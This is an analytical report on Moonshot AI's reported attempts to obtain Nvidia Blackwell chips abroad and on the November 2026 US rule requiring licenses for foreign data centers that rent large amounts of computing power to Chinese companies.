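Inference is easier than training to split across different kinds of chips, because each copy of the model runs separately. Moonshot could run some copies on Chinese chips and save its Nvidia chips for training. The reported European request suggests that this wasn't enough, since Moonshot wanted those Blackwells mainly for inference. But Moonshot could also have used capacity in Europe to serve foreign customers who don't want their data processed in China, and adding Huawei chips in Qingyang wouldn't meet that need.

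## Thailand and Indonesia: an accusation and a canceled deal

Moonshot also reportedly turned to Southeast Asia for Blackwell chips. In July 2026 the White House accused it of using some in Thailand. In November, The Information reported that Moonshot had dropped a $150 million deal to rent more in Indonesia, days after the US announced its rule on remote access.

### What the White House said about Thailand

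Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X on July 22 that Moonshot had "acquired GB300-equipped servers" and "accessed GB300s in Thailand, likely to train its AI models", Stan reported. Moonshot had unveiled Kimi K3 less than a week earlier.

"Acquired" suggests that Moonshot obtained machines, while "accessed" suggests that it used someone else's. Kratsios mentioned Thailand only in connection with access. In Ferreira's summary of the claim, Moonshot both bought Blackwell systems and rented time on foreign clouds. A Reuters story, published by The Standard in Hong Kong as *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*, combined the two, saying that Moonshot had acquired the servers and used them in Thailand.

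Another retelling, OODA Loop's *Moonshot AI plans larger model despite US chip restrictions*, made the accusation stronger. It reported that Kratsios said Moonshot had trained K3 at a data center in Thailand, but the sentence Stan quotes refers only to Moonshot's "AI models" and includes the word "likely".

### Which claim would be a violation

If Moonshot rented GB300s from a Thai company with no Chinese parent, it probably broke no US rule, because an ordinary rental needed no license. According to OODA Loop's summary, US rules might also have allowed Chinese companies to use Nvidia chips in Thailand. The servers could still have been exported illegally, for example if the Thai company had lied to the exporter about who would receive them.

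Buying was riskier because an exporter needed a license to send a GB300 server to Moonshot in China or to a Moonshot subsidiary in Thailand.

The dates complicate the case against a foreign subsidiary. The first GB300 systems reached customers in July 2025, so if Moonshot had any, it must have acquired them in the year before Kratsios's post. For most of that year, BIS had not settled whether the headquarters test still applied.

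In June, US officials worried that Chinese companies had been able to buy Blackwell servers legally through subsidiaries outside China, according to The Next Web's *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells*. A Bloomberg article carried by The Edge Singapore blamed the Trump administration for dropping some of Biden's restrictions without a coherent replacement. An exporter accused of supplying a Moonshot subsidiary in February 2026 could cite the officials' doubts about what had been legal in its defense, though BIS could answer that the test had applied all along.

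An exporter that had sent the servers to mainland China would have no such defense, because the license requirement for exports there was never in question. The most serious reading of Kratsios's post is therefore that Moonshot received GB300s in China. In the quoted words, Kratsios doesn't say where the acquired servers were.

### The evidence for the chip claims

Kratsios wrote that the government had "information", but the coverage of his post mentions no documents, supplier, delivery date or number of chips. He announced a conclusion before BIS, which would have to prove a violation, had reached one; the agency told The Information that same week that it was still investigating Chinese companies' access to American chips.

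The missing GPU count matters. If K3 trained on 30 trillion tokens, 8,000 Blackwell GPUs could have finished the main training run in about five weeks, according to the earlier estimate. A single rack of 72 would have needed more than ten years. One rack would still be useful for experiments, so "likely to train its AI models" could describe either case.

According to OODA Loop, three people told The Information that Moonshot had trained K3 on Nvidia chips, including Blackwells. This gives the accusation some support by making it more likely that Moonshot had access to such chips, but it doesn't establish that the company owned them or that they were in Thailand.

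The hardware descriptions don't quite match either. Moonshot reportedly linked eight-chip Blackwell servers in several data centers to train K3, but GB300s usually come in racks of 72. Moonshot may have used both kinds, or someone may have used "GB300" loosely for any recent Blackwell chip.

The government may also have evidence it can't publish without revealing how it was obtained. am730 (2026), a Hong Kong news outlet, reproduced the start of the post, in which Kratsios described an internal platform that Moonshot had supposedly built to copy American models. That level of detail suggests a source close to the company, but American labs could have worked out some of it from their own records, and outsiders can't check either possibility.

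### The replies

Moonshot did not immediately respond to Reuters. Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, called Kratsios's comments "entirely unfounded", but the quoted reply is about intellectual property and does not mention Thailand or GB300s.

China's Commerce Ministry responded on July 27. Its *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) says that the American accusations lack evidence and legal backing. It, too, discusses only the alleged copying of American models and the threat of sanctions, perhaps because the reporter's question didn't mention chips.

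Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued that the US should embrace Chinese AI instead of banning it, according to Stan. That is an objection to the policy that might follow from the accusation, not evidence about whether Moonshot had the chips. Huang had a commercial interest in opposing a ban, since Nvidia would like to sell to Chinese companies.

Thai authorities do not appear to have commented publicly. Thairath Online's *U.S. Accuses Chinese Startup Moonshot AI of Stealing Anthropic’s AI Model Technology* (2026), from one of Thailand's largest newspapers, quotes American and Chinese officials but nobody from the Thai government. Thai customs should have records of imported servers, so the government could probably check part of the story. But it has no duty to enforce American export rules and little to gain from taking sides.

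### The distillation dispute

The post's other accusation was that Moonshot had developed K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable model, or training K3 on Fable's outputs. Reuters reported in August that Moonshot rejected this accusation and told China's National Business Daily that K3's improvements came from original changes to the model's architecture.

Moonshot's explanation doesn't rule out distillation, since better architecture and distillation could both have helped. Anthropic had made a more detailed accusation in February, saying that Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax had used roughly 24,000 fake accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Those totals are for all three companies combined, and the exchanges took place months before K3 came out.

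The Commerce Ministry argued that Chinese models had followed American ones too quickly for distillation to explain their quality. This is a fair point about the long main training run, but a developer can use another model's outputs in the shorter stages that follow. The ministry also said many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

### The threat of a blacklisting

The same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote on X that if Chinese companies stole intellectual property through large-scale distillation, "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". Reuters reported that he was considering both measures against Moonshot. The timing supports that reading, though he didn't name a company or mention chips in the post.

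Bessent's Treasury Department can impose financial sanctions, but it can't put a company on the Entity List by itself. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments makes that decision, with the Treasury taking part where appropriate, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). An administration official told The Information in July that discussions about listing Moonshot were only preliminary.

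A listing can require a license for every item covered by US export rules, with a presumption of denial. This would add little to the restrictions on selling Blackwells to Moonshot, which were already that strict. But it would end the case-by-case review of H200s for China and cover ordinary servers, networking equipment and commercial software that suppliers could otherwise send without a license.

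Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) said that listing Chinese labs would effectively cut off US access without a license. That is an overstatement if it means access to the labs' models, since Americans could still download K3. A listing alone also wouldn't have stopped Moonshot from renting GPUs in July, but it might well have scared off the cloud company and the banks and investors Moonshot needed for its planned share listing in Hong Kong.

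In early December, there were still no reports that BIS had listed Moonshot. It was not among the seven companies BIS added in late November, all of them in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Those seven included Megaspeed and its Thai affiliate, but nothing published connects that affiliate to the GB300s in Kratsios's post.

BIS justified those seven listings by citing a "significant risk" that the companies would divert chips, but did not say that any of them had done so. If a risk is enough for a listing, lack of proof is probably not the main reason Moonshot is not on the list.

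Relations with China are a better explanation. Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that a panel of government agencies had approved blacklisting DeepSeek, the memory chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese companies, but that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. When Bessent made his threat a month later, Trump was due to meet China's president, Xi Jinping, in September, according to Thairath Online.

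Nearly 200 American startups also objected, urging their government not to cut off their access to Chinese open models, according to the Commerce Ministry. The ministry had an obvious reason to publicize this, but Axios also noted that American companies were increasingly choosing such models because they were cheaper.

### The Indonesian deal

On November 19, The Information reported, citing two unnamed sources, that Moonshot had scrapped a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips through a data center in Indonesia. The US had announced the remote access rule earlier that week.

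*中기업, 엔비디아 칩 수급난… AI 반도체 공급망 구축 박차* (박, 2026), a Korean newspaper article based on The Information's report, says that Moonshot had contracted with an Indonesian cloud company and expected to start using B300s in 2027 at the earliest. The accounts do not name the cloud company. The Commerce Department announced the rule on November 16, three days before The Information published its story.

Radar Digital's *TSMC and Samsung restrict chips to China; Moonshot cancels US$ 150 million* (2026) adds that Moonshot had agreed to pay about half of the price ($75 million) in advance, when similar deals normally require roughly 15% ($22.5 million). Radar Digital is a small site that retells other outlets' reporting, so this detail is less certain than the rest. It is also unclear whether Moonshot had paid anything or would get the money back. Moonshot has not publicly confirmed the cancellation.

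A large advance payment would make sense for a customer that might be blacklisted. It could also have financed the hardware. At the B200 server prices given earlier, $75 million would buy about 1,100 to 1,300 GPUs, and somewhat fewer if B300s cost more. If the payment did finance the hardware, the deal carried the legal risk of buying servers expressly for a Chinese customer, even before the November rule.

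The reports don't give the number of GPUs or the length of the lease. The table shows how many GPUs $150 million would rent around the clock at $3.00 per GPU-hour, the top of SemiAnalysis' cost estimate for B300s, and at $10.85, the late-November market price.

| Length of lease | GPUs at $3.00 per hour | GPUs at $10.85 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 5,700 | 1,580 |
| Two years | 2,850 | 790 |
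| Three years | 1,900 | 530 |

All of these are below the 8,000 GPUs that Moonshot reportedly wanted in Europe, and most are far below. The smallest is about twice the 256 B300s in the disputed loan documents from Beijing. With 1,580 B300s, Moonshot could run nearly 200 copies of K3.

### How much the cancellation says about the rule

Moonshot's cancellation is the clearest known case of the rule changing what a Chinese AI company did. The reporting names the customer and gives a specific sum, and the contract ended within days of the announcement. The Information's summary says only that Moonshot canceled after the rule came out, but 박 attributes the cancellation to the rule.

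Executives at other Chinese companies spoke more generally about the new US restrictions. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors on November 18, "This delays everyone in China", according to Radar Digital. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, expected some unavoidable short-term effects. Moonshot's deal involved only rented GPUs, but the restrictions also affected chip manufacturing, and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC had suspended some Chinese customers' orders. Lau and Wu may have been thinking of that as much as of rentals.

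The stage of the deal also fits the explanation. The rule gave cloud companies that were already serving Chinese customers 90 days to get a license, but the Indonesian company had not started yet. Moonshot's decision to cancel is slightly odd, because the provider was responsible for getting the license. Moonshot may have expected BIS to refuse, or wanted to get out before its advance payment was due. It also had good reason to avoid becoming a test case while American officials were discussing whether to blacklist it.

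But other obstacles appeared around the same time. Thailand Business News' *Nvidia Freezes AI Server Deliveries to Thailand and other Southeast Asian countries* (2026) reported on November 26 that Nvidia had told Dell, Supermicro and other partners to suspend deliveries of its advanced AI servers to Southeast Asia. If the Indonesian company was still waiting for its B300s, it might have had nothing to rent out even with a license. The new restrictions also required a license to ship certain chips to Indonesia, so the deal could have failed at that step even without a limit on remote access.

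Moonshot may also have replaced the capacity. Radar Digital mentions later reports that Moonshot hired another supplier in the region on undisclosed terms. If those reports are right, Moonshot may have lost little more than time, though the replacement could be much smaller or use older chips.

A single cancellation is also weak evidence of the rule's effect, because journalists are more likely to hear about a $150 million deal that collapses than a rental that continues. Measuring the effect would require knowing how many GPUs Chinese companies rented abroad before and after the rule, and how many licenses BIS granted. Those figures could not yet exist in early December, because existing providers were allowed to continue until mid-February 2027 while they applied for licenses.

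## The US rule of November 2026 on remote access to chips

Since November 19, 2026, US rules have required a license to supply advanced AI chips to a foreign data center that rents large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The 8,000 Blackwell GPUs that Moonshot reportedly wanted in Europe are about 24 times the threshold for requiring a license. A European provider would need a license to rent them to Moonshot even if it bought the chips before the rule.

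BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, so it took effect on publication and BIS is collecting comments afterward. BIS (2026) dated its press release November 15, but law firms put the release on November 16, and Macau Daily Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) put it on November 17, Macau time. Nothing in the rule applied until November 19.

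Under the rule's text, the data center can be anywhere abroad, and whether the rule applies depends on where the data center's customers have their headquarters. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) instead described the restricted data centers as being in arms-embargoed countries.

### How the license requirement works

BIS applied the new license requirement to the supply of chips, not to the act of giving a Chinese company remote access. Under section 744.24 of the export regulations, a company needs a license to send covered chips to a foreign country, or to transfer them within one, if it knows that a data center will use them to provide significant computing power to certain customers. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes that this narrows BIS's 2009 position on cloud computing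 but doesn't entirely reverse it. Computing time is still not an export in itself, but renting it to one of these customers can make it illegal to supply the chips without a license.

According to Morrison Foerster, the requirement covers advanced AI chips, the computers and servers that contain them, and the associated software and technology. It therefore covers every full-strength Hopper and Blackwell chip. It does not cover high-bandwidth memory, a component of these chips, when sold separately. Foreign server makers cannot avoid the requirement by building the chips into their own machines. BIS often exempts foreign products that contain only a small share of controlled American parts, but not in this case.

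The rule applies regardless of who owns the data center. Amazon would need a license to serve a large Chinese customer from a data center in Frankfurt, just as a German neocloud would. The rule probably doesn't cover a data center in Virginia, because chips that an American company buys and uses in the United States are never exported, and BIS describes the control as one on overseas data centers. If so, Moonshot could still rent Blackwells in the United States without a license under this rule, although few American clouds would want the publicity.

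A customer counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. The same test applies to Macau and the other countries in Group D:5, and BIS treats Hong Kong as part of China. Moonshot would not avoid the rule by renting through a Singaporean subsidiary or an independent reseller, because the rule covers direct and indirect access.

BIS also expects data centers and chip exporters to check their customers for any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. This check is broader than the license test. If Alibaba owned 10% of a French startup, for example, BIS would expect a provider to find that out, but the provider would not need a license to serve the startup, because the startup's headquarters and ultimate parent would both be French.

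The new control applies only if the exporter has "knowledge" of the Chinese customer at the time of the transaction, which includes awareness of a high probability that the customer is Chinese. This makes it less strict than the headquarters test for selling chips, under which an honest mistake can be a violation. But a provider that asks no questions gets little protection. ByteDance's Norwegian rental went through a subsidiary called Spring, and a provider now has to find out who owns a customer like that.

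### What counts as significant

The threshold is 12 million units of aggregate TPP, the speed measure that BIS uses to classify chips. A B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so a data center can provide up to 333 of them, or 41 eight-GPU servers, to Chinese customers without a license. The limit for H200s, at about 15,800 each, is roughly 760 GPUs.

The table shows how the threshold applies to deals discussed earlier. It uses 36,000 for the B300, the same as for the B200, though the B300's official figure may be higher.

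| Computing provided | Aggregate TPP | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 333 B200s | 12 million | Just under 1 |
| Moonshot's Indonesian deal, at the lowest estimate (530 B300s) | 19 million | 1.6 |
| ByteDance's access in Norway (about 2,000 B200s) | 72 million | 6 |
| Moonshot's reported European request (8,000 Blackwells) | 288 million | 24 |

Companies below the threshold can still have enough computing power for a startup or a research group, but not enough to keep up with the leading labs. With 333 B200s, Moonshot could run 20 copies of Kimi K3. On the assumptions used earlier, it could also repeat Kimi K2's main training run in a little over four months, but repeating K3's would take more than two years if K3 was trained on 30 trillion tokens.

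BIS bases the limit on TPP, which measures how fast chips are, not how long somebody uses them. Oddly, a Chinese company that rented 1,000 B200s for one afternoon would apparently exceed the limit, while one that used 300 of them continuously for five years would not.

It is also unclear whose computing a provider has to add up. BIS refers in some places to "an entity" with a Chinese headquarters and in others to "companies". If the limit applies to each customer, a data center could serve ten unrelated Chinese startups with 300 B200s each. If it applies to all of them together, the second of those startups would put the data center over the limit. The word "aggregate" fits the stricter reading, but it could also mean the sum of one customer's chips.

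BIS counts "linked data centers" together, so a provider cannot get around the limit by spreading one customer over several connected buildings. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Most large clouds work roughly this way. The firm advises companies with several sites to consider keeping the computing for Chinese customers separate from the rest.

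### Licenses, exceptions and deadlines

BIS will review providers' applications case by case, while sales of Blackwells to Moonshot's German subsidiary still face a presumption of denial. On paper, a provider therefore has a better chance of getting permission to rent 8,000 Blackwells to Moonshot than an exporter has of getting permission to sell the subsidiary one Blackwell server. The difference may be small in practice, because BIS can still refuse every application and the rule's stated purpose is to stop Chinese companies from getting remotely what they cannot buy.

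The main exception is for "commercial recommender systems", the software that online stores and social media companies use to choose what to show people. BIS reasons that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. ByteDance could therefore keep renting Blackwells to pick videos for TikTok users. The exception does not help Moonshot, because Kimi is a chatbot and coding assistant.

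The exception will be hard to police, because the GPUs used to recommend videos can also train a language model. A provider would need a license to allow such a switch, but it might not notice that a customer had made one. BIS could not have solved this by exempting certain hardware instead of a certain use, because hardware good enough for modern recommender systems is also good enough for chatbots.

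| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| November 19, 2026 | The rule takes effect |
| December 21, 2026 | Last day for qualifying shipments already on their way on November 19 |
| January 19, 2027 | Public comments close |
| February 17, 2027 | Data centers that were already serving large Chinese customers need a license to continue |

BIS wrote that these data centers must obtain a license within 90 days, so applying by then is not enough. A provider whose application is still pending at the February 17 deadline would have to cut off its customer or hope that BIS tolerates the delay.

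### The five countries

The rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customer is. BIS considers chips sent to these countries more likely than normal to be passed on to China. No European country is on the list, but the Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

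Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from this requirement if they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Microsoft can therefore ship Blackwells to its own data center in Malaysia without a license, while a Malaysian competitor needs one. The exemption doesn't cover remote access, so Microsoft would still need a license to rent a large cluster there to Moonshot.

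In the same rule, BIS tightened its checks on factories that make advanced chips for foreign designers and formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, which it had promised to do 18 months earlier.

### A European data center with 8,000 Blackwells

If a German cloud company with no Chinese parent receives Moonshot's request after November 19, whether it needs a license depends on what it plans to do.

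| What the German company does | License needed under the remote access rule? |
|---|---|
| Orders 8,000 GPUs to rent to Moonshot | Yes, before the supplier ships them |
| Starts renting out 8,000 GPUs that it already has | Yes, before the rental starts |
| Continues a rental that began before November 19 | Yes, by February 17, 2027 |
| Rents 300 B200s to Moonshot at one site | Probably not, if it has no other Chinese customers |
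| Runs Kimi K3 for its own customers and pays Moonshot a share | Probably not |

Moonshot reportedly wanted the cluster mainly for inference, which the rule covers. The summary at the top of the document could mislead readers because it mentions only stopping Chinese companies from using chips to *train* advanced models, but BIS later refers to computing power for the "training or running" of such models. Whether a license is required depends on how much computing the data center provides and to whom. The customer's use of it doesn't matter, except for recommender systems.

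The new rule is much broader than BIS's May 2025 warning to cloud providers, which covered only training for military or weapons purposes. Under the rule, a provider needs a license even if it is certain that Moonshot will use the chips only to answer office workers' questions.

The rule also covers chips already installed. US export law treats a new use of a controlled item within a foreign country as a transfer, which can require a license even if the item does not move. BIS applied this to renting, so if a data center starts providing significant computing to Chinese companies after it has received its chips, the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer needs a license. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even to a company that had no part in the original sale.

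BIS was much more cautious in May. Its memo about Chinese subsidiaries let data centers keep using the chips they had and, as The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole* pointed out, did not cut off repairs. Under the November rule, a German company with 8,000 idle Blackwells has no legal advantage over one that has not ordered them yet.

The consequences are less clear for a provider that was already renting to a Chinese company and misses the February deadline. BIS wrote that such a provider would "face future export restrictions". This could mean only that the provider would have trouble buying more chips, a milder threat than a fine for the existing rental. It could also be loose wording for putting the provider on a blacklist. Moonshot's European talks became public only two weeks before the rule, so a rental of this size had probably not started in time for the question to matter.

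Servicing is another gray area. A replacement GPU is a covered chip, so a supplier that knows the data center serves Moonshot would need a license to send one. The same applies to controlled software. Changing a broken fan is harder to classify. It isn't a problem if the provider has the licenses it needs. Otherwise, a repair company might refuse the job, because US rules generally forbid anyone to service an item they know was transferred illegally.

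Moonshot could try to stay under the threshold by renting from many companies. It would need 25 unrelated providers with 320 B200s each. This could work for inference, since each provider's 320 GPUs would make five of the 64-GPU groups that Moonshot recommends, but it could not work for training a large model.

But Moonshot would have to manage 25 contracts, and its own software would presumably distribute users among the sites. BIS might then treat the sites as linked data centers, even though the providers had no connection to each other. The definition seems to have been written for a cloud company that links its own buildings, and it is unclear whether it covers links made by a customer.

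The arrangement in the last row of the table is the most promising for Moonshot. When a European cloud company runs the published K3 model and sells access to it, the company's own customers use the computing, and Moonshot gets only money. The rule covers computing provided "to or for" a Chinese company, so BIS could argue that a revenue share makes the service "for" Moonshot. That argument would be weak as long as the host finds its own customers. It would be much stronger if Moonshot sent users of its own app to the host's servers, because the host would then be serving Moonshot's users.

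### How the United States could enforce it

A rental is harder to detect than a shipment because nothing passes through customs. BIS depends on providers to investigate their customers, and on leaks, company filings and loan records like those that exposed earlier deals. German law does not require a provider in Germany to report its Chinese customers to the US government.

The chip supply gives the United States much more power over such a provider. A cloud company needs each new generation of Nvidia chips to stay in business, and its supplier would break the law by shipping chips it knew were for a large, unlicensed rental to a Chinese customer. The supplier therefore has its own reason to ask who the cloud company's customers are.

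Suppliers have gone further than the rule requires. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) relayed a CNBC report that sellers of Nvidia chips had told neoclouds they would get no GPUs if any of their capacity went to Chinese companies. The rule allows 333 B200s without a license and more with one. About two weeks earlier, Nvidia's reported quota for overseas cloud partners had left 49% of their capacity for Chinese customers.

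This caution makes commercial sense. Chips are scarce, so a seller that turns away one neocloud can easily find another buyer, while an illegal sale could bring fines or prosecution. If the report is accurate, the sellers' policy matters more to Moonshot than the details of the threshold. Moonshot can rent only from providers that already have enough chips and don't mind losing access to new ones, and few growing cloud companies are in that position.

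Lenders have also become careful. In early December, *No Red Flags* (2026), an article by Nanos, Patel and Sherman for the research firm SemiAnalysis, reported that capital markets were pulling back from anything related to China. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of the article, adds that banks had put some loans on hold after Nvidia told partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. A European neocloud usually has to borrow to buy 8,000 GPUs, so a bank's refusal would end the project before BIS saw an application.

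The US government can fine or prosecute a provider that breaks the rule, or add it to the Entity List. BIS also threatened countries that "tolerate evasion" with import restrictions, new license requirements and a lower status in the US export control system, but it didn't explain what counts as tolerating evasion. European governments don't have to copy the American rule, and EU law probably allows such a rental, so Germany could hardly stop one just because the US government objected. The United States seems unlikely to restrict imports from Germany over a single cluster, but a government with dozens of such clusters in its territory might have to take the threat seriously.

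### How the rule came about

Congress had tried to close the gap first. On January 13, 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, sponsored by Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. The bill would explicitly authorize BIS to control remote access to restricted technology. Gear Live, a technology site, quoted John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, as saying that the bill would treat cloud computing "just like physical chips". The Senate had not passed the bill when BIS published its rule.

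The bill's supporters thought BIS needed new authority because it regulates the movement of goods, and using a chip remotely doesn't move any. An attorney quoted by Tom's Hardware called this limit widely acknowledged, according to Gear Live. This limit helps explain why BIS tied its rule to the chips. Requiring a license for a new shipment is well within what the agency has always done. Its position on installed chips is more open to challenge, since a provider could argue that renting to a different customer is not a new use of the hardware. If a court agreed, most of the rule would stand, but every GPU already in Europe would be exempt.

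The Remote Access Security Act would remove much of that doubt. It might also let BIS regulate data centers in the United States, which the November rule does not seem to cover. In December, Nanos and colleagues still listed the bill among upcoming legislation, so Congress has not lost interest because of the rule.

Moonshot's success helped start the administration's work on remote access. In early August, a few weeks after Kimi K3 came out, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that a US agency was mapping how Chinese companies legally rented Nvidia chips abroad. The same month, *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* (Tom's Hardware) relayed a report that officials were drafting a rule and could share it with industry as early as September.

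US officials already suspected Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, of passing Nvidia chips to Chinese customers, though it denied illegally diverting any. In early November, its links to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, became a scandal. Huang resigned the week before the rule came out and was back in the job by early December.

Drafting of the rule had started months before the scandal, so the scandal can't have prompted it, though it may well have affected the timing. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*, which cited two people familiar with the process, said the rule could help the department answer its critics. Morrison Foerster mentioned predictions that Congress would closely examine the administration's record on chips reaching China.

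The rule treats renting GPUs to Chinese customers separately from smuggling GPUs to China, though people often confuse the two. The remote access requirement covers rentals, while the license requirement for the five countries is mainly meant to prevent smuggling. Only the remote access requirement applies to a European provider that keeps its chips where they are.

According to BIS, officials at the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and told the agency to issue it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. BIS will still have to answer companies' questions about terms like "linked data centers" and decide on their applications.

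### Whether to control rented computing

The basic argument for the rule is that if a Blackwell chip is too dangerous to sell to Moonshot, it makes little sense to let Moonshot use 8,000 of them remotely. BIS calls the rule a logical extension of its existing controls and argues that advanced models could help China develop weapons, spy on computer networks and spread disinformation. Before November, the controls mostly determined who owned the chips Chinese labs used and where those chips were, which caused the labs some inconvenience.

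This argument depends on the case for restricting sales, and Nvidia opposes that restriction. In written remarks for a congressional hearing in early December, Huang again argued that Nvidia should be allowed to sell chips to China, according to Macau Daily Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). The usual reasoning is that Chinese developers who use American chips also write their software for them, which keeps the rest of the world on American technology, and that the sales pay for American research. Renting has the same effects, so anyone who accepts the argument for sales should also accept it for rentals.

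Critics of this view can reply that Chinese labs want Nvidia's chips because the chips are better, and that better chips produce better competing models. Both sides can cite Kimi K3. Nvidia benefits because companies around the world run the model on its hardware, but American AI labs lose customers to it. Whether this is good for the United States overall depends on whether one cares more about its lead in chips or in models.

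Some people who support restrictions on sales might still prefer not to restrict renting. A chip in Frankfurt stays under the control of a company that American officials can pressure. The provider can record how the customer uses it and cut off access if there is a war or a violation, which nobody can do with a server in Qingyang. If Chinese companies will get the computing anyway, renting gives Washington more influence than smuggling does.

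How convincing this is depends on what the customer does. If Moonshot uses the cluster for inference, cutting off its access stops the service at once. If it uses the cluster for training, cutting off access after the run is useless, because a finished model the size of K3 could be copied out of the data center in about two minutes over a fast connection, and the provider can't recall it. A provider that monitors the cluster can see how many GPUs are busy and how much they communicate, which gives some idea of whether the customer is training a model, but not of what the model is for.

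This suggests a rule that is strict on training and more relaxed about inference. BIS treats them the same and has some practical reasons for doing so. A provider would have to watch continuously to make sure that an inference cluster wasn't used for training, and reinforcement learning, which is a form of training, consists largely of inference. BIS could still make the distinction when it grants licenses, for example by allowing a rental on the condition that the GPUs run only published models and that the provider keeps logs. The case-by-case policy leaves room for such conditions, and if BIS uses them, the rule will work more like supervision than a ban.

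Another objection is that the rule burdens other countries. A German company that owns the chips in its data center, and may have bought them before Washington proposed a rule, now needs American permission to serve some customers. It also has to pay for the investigations that BIS demands. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or canceled since the rule, about 16 times the yearly rent for 8,000 B300s at November prices. That figure covers everything that happened after the rule, including Nvidia's halt on shipments to Southeast Asia, so the remote access requirement probably accounts for only part of it.

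Supporters can answer that the rule will hurt few European companies. It affects only those with large Chinese customers, and demand for Blackwells is so high that these providers can rent them to somebody else. This is a fair point while the shortage lasts. It is weaker for Southeast Asia, where developers planned some of their data centers for Chinese customers and the exemption for American companies gives an advantage to local clouds' biggest competitors.

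Neither European officials nor the large cloud companies appear to have commented publicly on the rule by early December. Both may be waiting to see how BIS handles the first applications, or may prefer to submit comments before the January deadline. Objecting would also be awkward for the EU. It wants more control over its own computing, but it would be arguing for the right to rent scarce European GPUs to Chinese companies while European companies are looking for capacity.

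Beijing had already objected to the narrower memo in May, according to *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (Liu, 2026), although lawyers saw that memo mostly as a clarification. *Trump administration issues new warning to US companies about risks* (Macau Daily Times, 2026) reported that on November 30 the administration warned American companies that six new Chinese decrees could expose them to penalties in China for obeying US law. Their employees could also face limits on travel into or out of China. Even if Beijing did not have the chip rule in mind, a cloud company with offices in both countries might now risk punishment by the US for serving Moonshot and by China for refusing to.

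Opponents of the rule also argue that it will push Chinese labs toward Chinese chips, and that once a lab has adapted its software to Huawei's hardware, it has less reason to return to Nvidia. This is probably partly true, but the Chinese government was already encouraging labs to switch. Chinese chipmakers also seem to be limited more by production than by demand, since new domestic clusters fill up within days. If so, the rule will mostly leave Chinese labs with less computing power for the next few years, and will affect their choice of chips later.

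Some of the demand may go to smugglers instead. Nanos and colleagues wrote that SemiAnalysis estimates restricted Nvidia chips with a total power of more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. That would be enough for about 86 clusters of the size Moonshot reportedly wanted in Europe. The estimate comes from one firm and is hard to check, but even a tenth of it would be enough for more than eight such clusters. If smuggled chips are that plentiful, closing the legal route could raise their price and attract more smugglers unless BIS also gets better at stopping shipments.

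AIAIAI.FYI also relays SemiAnalysis's prediction that Chinese labs may train their models in China and run them overseas. Moonshot would then use its scarce chips in China to train K4 and leave more of its foreign customers to hosts like Amazon and Microsoft. The rule makes this more attractive, because a host that runs Kimi for its own customers probably doesn't need a license, while a European data center that rents Moonshot the same GPUs needs one.
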